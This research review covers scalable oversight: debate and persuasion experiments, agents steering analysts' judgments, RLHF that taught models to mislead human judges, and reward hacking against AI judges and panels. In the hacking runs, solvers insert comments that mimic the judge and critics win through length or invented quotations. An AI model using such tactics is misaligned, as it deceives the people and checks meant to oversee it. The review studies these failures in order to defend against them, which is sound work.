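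After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about whether either side had seemed biased. Among those who had read a rewritten debate, 30% (88 people) correctly named the biased side and 11% (33 people) correctly named the device. Judges who correctly named the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but because the question came after the verdict, judges who had already rejected one side's case may also have been readier to call that side biased.

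Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Directing judges towards physical evidence might therefore help, but some stories may have had a clearer physical clue. Higher accuracy also does not mean the rewriting moved these judges less. Judges also rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, but the paper's main results do not cover whether confident judges were more accurate or harder to sway.

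### Analysts who adopted an agent's random preferences

Unlike the judges of the detective debates, who heard both sides, people who work with an AI system often hear only its view. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

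*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the analysts had to make. They chose whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, which of two statistical methods to use, which farms to include, and whether to weight farms by production or count them equally. Finally, they recommended extending or ending the programme. Both options were defensible each time. For every decision, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. Its instructions were to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

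Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found that analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the first four decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This means an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. In the detective debates, the same difference was 17 points. The trials differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause, but the lack of an opponent probably contributed. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

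Many of them probably had no opinion when the agent gave its own. But of those who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent contradicted them. That was 53 points more than when it agreed with them, which implies that about 7% switched in that case.

The coin flip had a smaller effect on the final recommendation (17 points), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent still had a strong indirect influence. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences on the first four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who checked only how an analyst got from the estimate to the recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

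The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately but often seemed unaware of how much the agent had shaped them. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. A reader could not have told from the analysts' confidence or stated reasons which of them had simply gone along with the agent.

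The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had begun.

The instruction to take a side may have made the agent more insistent than usual. But an agent with no assigned side also showed strong preferences, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs in a separate check. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. A shared adviser would thus lower the effective number of judges, even if they never spoke to one another.

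### AI against expert human persuaders

The analysts may have deferred to the agent because it was doing the technical work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion on political questions, where people had less reason to defer. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

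The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
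|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Every lead in the table is statistically significant, and no individual persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

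The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI still averaged more exchanges per conversation than they did (6.4 against 4.7), so the number of exchanges does not explain the original lead.

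Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI persuades people by giving them more information faster. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that support this conclusion, in which the factual richness of an AI model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how far it tailored the replies to the listener. But the limits on the AI made its replies shorter and slower as well as reducing the number of facts, and people may also be impressed by a long, instant answer, whatever it contains. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. This is weak evidence against the information explanation, because the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation.

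If longer arguments are more persuasive, limiting their length should help oversight. The word limit in Carro and colleagues' debates, for example, kept either side from winning by writing more. Consultancy has no opponent to balance the consultant's words. A human expert trying to correct a fluent AI system in real time would be at the same disadvantage as the debaters.

### Misled but still confident

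Weighting judges' votes by confidence reduces the harm from persuasion only if the people misled are unsure of their verdicts. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 short news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, and to rate their confidence in each judgment, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.86 for fallacious comments and 3.90 for sound ones.

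These two averages alone don't show that confidence is uninformative, because someone who spots a fallacy should be as sure of a low rating as someone who recognises a sound argument is of a high one. The study's authorship labels provide a better test. Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups and told four of the groups who had supposedly written the comments. People had written all of the comments with AI assistance.

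| Stated author | Average logic rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None given | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |

Sound comments were rated about 3.84 whatever the label. Labeling the comments as human-written therefore removed about two thirds of the difference in ratings between fallacious and sound ones, yet people in this group were about as confident as those in the others. A rule that dropped low-confidence ratings would have kept most of the misled ratings. Confidence was significantly lower for fallacious comments only in the group that saw no label, and only by 0.11 points.

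AI advice can raise people's confidence while lowering their accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, designed so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the advice hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

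For oversight, the loss of "I don't know" answers matters as much as the loss of accuracy. A judge who declines to answer can prompt a developer to find a better-informed judge. If the judge instead repeats the AI's answer with high confidence, a confidence-weighted vote counts that answer as a strong human verdict.

People don't necessarily think worse of an adviser that misleads them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers secretly promoted worse options, such as a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. The 233 participants rated their options before and after the conversation. The misleading advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with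 a friend. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

### When it is reasonable to be moved

People should change their minds when they learn something relevant, and a judge whom no argument could move would be useless. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI may have persuaded people by telling them things they did not know. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had some reason to trust their agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. If the two groups were otherwise similar, following the agent was a sensible general policy.

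However, that policy did not protect the analysts from a random preference. An agent's recommendation is normally evidence because the agent would have recommended something else if the facts had been different. Here a coin flip had determined the recommendation, so it was worthless as evidence, although the arguments that came with it might still have been good.

Probability theory gives a standard for how far a judge should move. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and knows that a persuader will argue for it either way. The judge expects a strong case 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A strong case should then raise the judge's belief to 67%, and a weak one should lower it to 25%. Strong cases will turn up 60% of the time, so the average belief afterwards is

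0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%

This judge changes their mind often, but not in the persuader's favour on average. If judges predictably move towards whichever side somebody argues for, they are not allowing enough for the fact that an advocate would have found something to say even if that side were wrong.

Real participants may fall short of this standard without being foolish. The analysts did not know that the agent's preferences were random. People who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI may have underestimated how strong the case for a policy was, so a strong argument should have moved them. To test this, researchers could have the same AI argue against the policy with a different group. If it moved people equally far the other way, the shifts would be little evidence about the policy's merits. In the published experiments, the persuaders argued only for the positions that the debaters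 had chosen.

The detective debates are the strongest evidence that some of the movement is unreasonable, because the rewritten versions used the same evidence as the originals, apart from the extra reason in the longer speeches. But each judge gave only one verdict, after reading the whole debate. The 8.6 points come from comparing different people, so they can't be used to calculate a correction rate or a misleading rate. These rates can't be calculated from Anthropic's trial either, because neither option was wrong. The trial also didn't test whether the analysts would have resisted a clearly bad choice. Marcoccia and colleagues could detect only harm, because the advice was never right.

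Advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong allows a fairer test. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom problems, each with an AI recommendation. Six recommendations matched the experts' chosen answer, and six were misleading. One group recorded their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first.

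When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a right final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that had judged independently first. When the recommendation was right, that group's odds were about 18% lower, not a statistically significant difference (the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher). Recording a first verdict thus made people harder to mislead, but may also have made them less willing to accept correct advice. Debate trials usually collect a first verdict only to measure changes of mind, but recording one may also make judges more resistant to bad arguments.

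## Training runs and theory: what happens when AI is optimised against its judges

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told an AI system which tactics to use or which side to take. In training, a system earns reward over many thousands of attempts for whatever wins a judge's approval, so it may learn tactics that nobody thought to test. Error rates measured before training may therefore underestimate how often the judge errs on the system's answers afterwards.

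### Human judges before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this change with human judges. They trained two models that are small by current standards, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The reading model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit in Khan and colleagues' study, and the other from people who compared chatbots' replies on a public website. In a pilot study for the programming task, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

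Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| | Reading, reward from judges of similar arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
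|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong (before, after) | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved (before, after) | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. The false-positive rate in the last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the increase.

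In the first reading run, the judges' accuracy fell from 57% to 41.5%. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 11 independent judges would have been right about 69% of the time before training and 28% afterwards. Adding judges would thus have made the panel more accurate before training but less accurate afterwards.

Approvals also became weaker evidence that a program was sound. If the students approved 80% of sound programs both before and after training, an approval would have multiplied the odds of soundness by 0.80/0.296, or 2.7, before training and by only 1.7 afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, that halves the weight of an approval. Anyone who had fixed the judges' weights before training would have trusted their approvals too much.

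The judges' confidence ratings offered little protection against wrong approvals. After the AI was trained, the reading judges approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while the programming judges mostly chose 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged judges from choosing 50%.

The judges were still careful after the model was trained. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of judges made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people cannot account for the result.

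The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, contradicted itself less and used subtler fallacies. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests that judges typically wrote, without having seen them. In one case, the judge accepted its program even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to spot.

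When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had caught deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model.

The time limits were short, and judges with more time or skill might have done better. No one argued against the model, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate.

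### Debate training with a fixed AI judge

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can easily give, and the main training runs of 2026 used AI models as judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge and never updated it. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

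In direct training, the model wrote a solution and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In debate training, a critic first argued against the solution, and the judge read both before giving its eight verdicts. The solver's reward was unchanged, and the critic's was the share of unfavourable verdicts. One model learned both roles. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers.

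| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held roughly steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between direct training and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is only two points, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not falling after its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

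Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's or the critic's words. About 90% of solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge was the same model throughout and only its input had changed.

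Two changes did not help, though they might seem to make judging easier. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, as is usual in RLHF, the model learned to exploit the verdicts faster than when the judge assessed single solutions. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. Skill at mathematics then carried over poorly to new problems, but skill at convincing the judge carried over well. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does. If so, a system could learn a trick from a few problems and then use it widely.

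### Critics that hack the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, that accuracy collapsed. The results in the table come from runs that limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. A limit that short can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

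In most of these runs, the critic was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first, but it was rewarded only for unfavourable verdicts, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. The blog post describes critiques in capital letters in which the critic demanded a verdict against the solution.

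Brown-Cohen and Kenton find some of this acceptable because only the solver's first answer matters after training. The critic can therefore make the strongest case for its side whether or not that side is right, as a defence lawyer does. The two researchers are less comfortable with critiques that win by sheer volume, since the length limit needed to stop them may also exclude real objections.

A rebuttal can help if the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could rebut the critic, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal.

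*When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debates on code and logic without training the debaters, and also found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The paper recommends checking whether a judge verifies a critique or just takes the critic's word. A judge who takes the critic's word gives a trained critic no reason to find real errors.

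A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may still have trouble convincing a judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

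Wells and colleagues, whose concurrent work Kenton and colleagues discuss, had more trouble with the critic. They trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems, with a much weaker model as the judge. The solver became more accurate than it did without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longest version of the debate, the critic learned to say in its first turn that a solution seemed correct, then call it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These findings come mainly from one set of runs with a single random seed.

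A solver can improve while the verdicts on its work get worse, because it learns from the difference between how often right and wrong solutions win approval. Suppose a lenient judge approves 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, while a harsh judge approves 50% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. With either judge, a right solution is 40 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one.

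The two judges' verdicts differ greatly as evidence. An approval from the lenient judge multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 1.8, and a rejection multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 5. For the harsh judge, an approval multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 5, and a rejection multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 1.8. A solver trained without an opponent tends to make a judge more lenient, which makes approvals weaker evidence, while a critic that hacks the judge makes rejections weaker evidence.

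### Errors that fool a whole panel

If each judge has different weaknesses, a panel should be harder to hack than a single judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with grade-school mathematics problems. The language model Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them without an answer key, and then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by stopping it from reasoning before it answered.

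After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of answers, up from 72%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%. The difference between the approval rate and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With 80% of answers wrong, it could have reached 80 points, and it measured 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 76–88% of the time and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks a system still mostly gets wrong.

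Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three approving | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the mildest of three runs. On average across the runs, the unanimous panel approved 65% of wrong answers after training. The model had learned to fool one judge, and the same answers fooled judges from other companies.

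When the panel was used as the judge during training, the share of wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%. The share approved by the larger Qwen model, which had no part in this reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou offers a mathematical explanation. If each judge is more likely to approve a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges agree about what looks plausible, then the same is true of any voting rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer. Such rules include majority votes, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights. Changing the weights cannot help once training has produced wrong answers that every judge approves. The explanation also implies that the effective number of judges may shrink during training, because a correlation measured beforehand reflects errors made before any system was optimised against the judges.

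One change that did work was requiring the judge to write down its own answer before assessing the model's. It then approved only 1.2% of wrong answers, whereas merely telling it to recompute the answer left that figure at 72%. Zhou also trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and approved that answer only if it matched the judge's own. This judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers.

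This remedy requires a judge that can do the task. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems when it was allowed to reason, so as a judge it was far better at mathematics than the restricted version in training. In a test on code, writing a solution first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out most essays, plans and research proposals.

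Hacking also does not happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's approval rate rose in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy, and stayed about the same in the other two.

### What carries over to human judges

None of these studies trained debaters on human verdicts. Wen and colleagues used human judges but no debate, and the others used AI judges. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, so people overseeing a far more capable system may fail in different ways.

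Some of the tactics would probably not work on people. For example, a person is unlikely to mistake a comment in the solver's text for their own opinion. Other tactics are more worrying. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues told a model to use length, technical-sounding language and faulty logic, but did not test whether a model would learn such tactics by itself. The training runs suggest that it would. Without being told to, Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to use length, their solver adopted an authoritative tone, and Wen and colleagues' reading model learned to use subtle fallacies.

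Wen and colleagues' results also show that a system can mislead a person without training on that person's verdicts. Their reading models trained on other people's preferences, as captured by a reward model, and still fooled the freelancers. This is the human counterpart of Zhou's finding that hacked answers fool new judges, and it suggests that replacing the judges after training would not restore the old error rates.

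People have some advantages as judges, since they can compare notes, recognise a trick they have seen before and refuse to be hurried. Carro and colleagues found that, after debates between untrained debaters, people corrected their verdicts more reliably than weaker AI models did. But in RLHF the system usually trains against a reward model, which stays fixed until somebody updates it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimisation to find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it.

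They also expect people to do less of the judging. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), too much for anyone to read quickly. People would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure. Human error would then matter most in the audits. Wen and colleagues point out that a developer who spot-checks a few answers can be fooled just as the judges were.

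A human jury might resist hacking better than Zhou's panels if its members differ more in what they find plausible. Liu and colleagues cite research on both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries. They also suggest using checklists and explicit criteria, which have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent with one another, but a system in training could learn to satisfy a checklist.

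Asking people to record their own answer first has more direct support. It made Yan's trainee teachers harder to mislead, much as it did Zhou's AI judges. But it can only protect judges who can reach a sensible answer by themselves, and oversight is hardest when judges can't do that.

### Letting the opponent overwrite human answers

If many people share an error, a safe procedure has to reach the right result despite it. Researchers at UK AISI have proposed a form of debate meant to do this. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. People answer simpler questions along the way, and the debate relies on their answers.

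Bob may also choose a rule that marks up to 1% of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. He can also mark questions that people got right and falsify the answers. With ideal players, Alice therefore wins only if her argument would still hold if any 1% of the answers were wrong.

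The rule rewards arguments that do not depend on a single human judgment. Suppose Alice's whole case that a program is secure depends on one human answer about how it stores passwords. Bob marks that question and wins, even if the answer was right. But if Alice has three separate arguments, each sufficient on its own, and Bob's allowance only lets him mark the questions behind two of them, she wins.

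Bob could not list every question in advance. The researchers therefore suggest saving a copy of him once he has seen the claim, and asking the copy whether to mark each question as it comes up. They would reset the copy every time so that its reply can't depend on earlier parts of the debate. To enforce the limit, they would put sample questions to the copy and count how many it marks.

The proposal does not specify whether the 1% is a share of the questions people ordinarily face or of the questions trained debaters end up asking, and the two sets may have little in common. Suppose Alice's argument relies on answers to 200 questions about an unusual kind of code. These make up far less than 1% of ordinary questions, so under the first reading Bob could overwrite all 200 answers, and Alice would lose even if she was right. If the 1% refers to those 200 questions alone, Bob can overwrite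 only two answers, and a sound argument has a chance. But then the assumption about human error is much harder to defend, because debaters who benefit from mistakes may ask mostly about things that people get wrong.

Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, so they could have teams of experts with plenty of time answer a sample. The differences between the experts' answers and ordinary answers would give an estimate of the error rate. This fails on questions that the experts also get wrong. Another option the researchers mention is to raise Bob's allowance until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. That gives the most protection possible while keeping debates useful, but it may not be enough.

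The guarantee also assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability. In practice, Bob may be unable to identify which human answers are wrong, and the researchers are unsure how much of the result holds when the debaters' ability is limited.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

The overwriting rule handles errors in single answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that people may judge every piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces wrongly. Its main case is a developer who uses AI-written research to decide whether the next system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goal.

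Suppose ten studies, all based on the same theory of how AI systems behave, each suggest that the system is not scheming. The developer starts at even odds, and each study doubles the odds that the system is not scheming. If the studies were independent, the odds would reach 1,024 to 1, a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies show nothing, the chance of scheming is about 5%. That is 50 times higher, even though no single result was overstated.

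Such correlation can come from shared theories and methods, from training data or weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) shared by the AI systems that do the research, or from biases shared by the people who review it. Measuring correlations between pairs of studies can miss the problem, because three studies that are each wrong half the time can be uncorrelated in every pair and yet never all be right together. Correlations can also change suddenly. For example, if a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

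According to the paper, existing oversight procedures have no satisfactory way to deal with this. Debate breaks a claim into smaller claims that logically imply it, and assumes that a person can judge each one clearly and correctly. But a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain estimates, some of which depend on each other in ways nobody has noticed. Experts may also disagree about the smaller claims, for example about how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

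Relying on a few decisive studies would reduce the number of possible correlations, but the developer would then have to trust whoever picked them. Safety engineers sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams with probabilities that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. These help with known dependencies but omit any shared assumption that nobody has recognised.

Other sciences face the same difficulty and often recover because later experiments expose the mistake. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, after experiments and a better theory counted against it. The paper warns that a developer may rely on a mistaken assessment and release a dangerous system before later experiments can correct it.

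## Rules for weighting confidence and for testing whether changed verdicts are corrections

Training can change how often judges err, so a developer needs to be able to check and revise its rules for weighting their verdicts as training goes on. Researchers have tested some of the available rules against an alternative on questions with known answers. Others are partly tested, with mixed results or results from a related task, and the rest are only proposed. UK AISI still lists as an open question whether weighting human verdicts by confidence improves the trained model.

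### Paying judges to state their real confidence

A scoring rule rewards a judge based on the probability the judge stated and the answer that turned out to be right. The rule is proper if reporting their real belief gives the judge the highest expected reward, and strictly proper if every other report gives less. Such rules began in weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the Brier score as an example of a strictly proper rule.

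Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through a payment based on the same squared gap between the report and the outcome:

payment = 100 × (1 − (r − x)²)

Here r is the reported probability that a claim is true, and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The table shows what a judge who is really 75% sure can expect from four different reports.

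| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 75% | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 79 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 75 |

The honest report earns the most on average, and exaggerating confidence lowers the average payment as much as understating it by the same amount. Not every plausible payment rule has this property. If the judge earned 100 times the probability given to the right answer, a judge who was 75% sure would average 75 by reporting 100% but only 62.5 by reporting 75%.

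Honest reporting is optimal only for a judge who cares about the average payment. Liu and Saona point out that a sufficiently risk-averse judge will report 50% and take the certain 75. One remedy is to pay judges in chances of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a rule of this kind with an $8 prize in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. Someone who is 80% sure and says so has a 96% chance of the prize if right and a 36% chance if wrong, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% instead lowers the overall chance only to 83%, so honesty is still optimal, but the penalty for understating confidence by 10 points is tiny.

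In their experiment, students reported the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one. The researchers had told them the true chance, so any other report was false. Students who saw the exact chance of winning that each report gave them tended to give answers closer to 50% than the truth. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports a rate of false reports above 40% and only 15% of participants being truthful throughout. Students who saw no figures gave fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias.

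The shading was large enough to change a scientific conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women among participants who had not seen the figures, but the difference vanished among those who had. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage honest reports in practice. A developer should therefore pay judges by a proper rule and tell them that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, but not show them the payment table. This advice is only partly tested, because the evidence comes from students reporting known odds, not from judges of AI arguments.

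A proper rule may also give judges too little reason to read carefully. Under the payment in the table, a judge who reads nothing can report 50% and collect 75. If careful reading would leave the judge 75% sure of one answer or the other, it raises the expected payment by only 6.25. With a plain bonus of 100 for the right answer, the same reading would raise the expected payment by 25, from 50 to 75, but the judge would have no reason to state an exact probability. Liu and Saona prove that encouraging research conflicts with eliciting exact probabilities whenever payments have a cap and there are two possible outcomes. In that case, there is always a rule that encourages research as strongly as possible while paying the same for all reports on one side of the judge's starting belief. A developer can add the two payments together, and honesty stays optimal for a judge who wants the highest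 average payment. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on judges of AI arguments.

Both payments require a known answer, so a developer can make them only on test questions mixed in with the real ones. Paying judges for agreeing with the majority would be easier, but it would reward them for predicting one another's mistakes.

### When to drop or escalate an unsure verdict

There is little need to drop a single judge's unsure verdict once the developer has recalibrated confidence, because log-odds weighting already gives a verdict at 55% almost no influence. The more important decision is whether to accept the panel's combined answer or pay for a better one. Suppose the combined answer has a probability P of being right and an expert would be right with probability E. Escalating to the expert is worthwhile if

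(E − P) × cost of an error > cost of the expert

If an error costs $500, the expert costs $50, and experts are right 90% of the time, the developer should escalate whenever P is below 80%.

Carro and colleagues have partly tested this rule. They showed through debates that confidence can help decide which verdicts need a second look, but they did not send the unsure cases to anyone better informed.

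Judges should also be able to say that they cannot tell. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered raters the option "Can't confidently assess" and counted it as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but in oversight such an answer should send the question to an expert.

Escalating only unsure verdicts would miss the mistakes that everybody makes confidently, so a random sample of confident verdicts should go to experts too. If 10% of confident verdicts are wrong, a sample of 50 will include at least one error more than 99% of the time, but this helps only if the experts can recognise the error.

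Experts may also disagree, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that they will on some safety questions. A developer who averages their answers into one confident figure hides a disagreement that should affect the decision.

### Routing questions between people and AI raters

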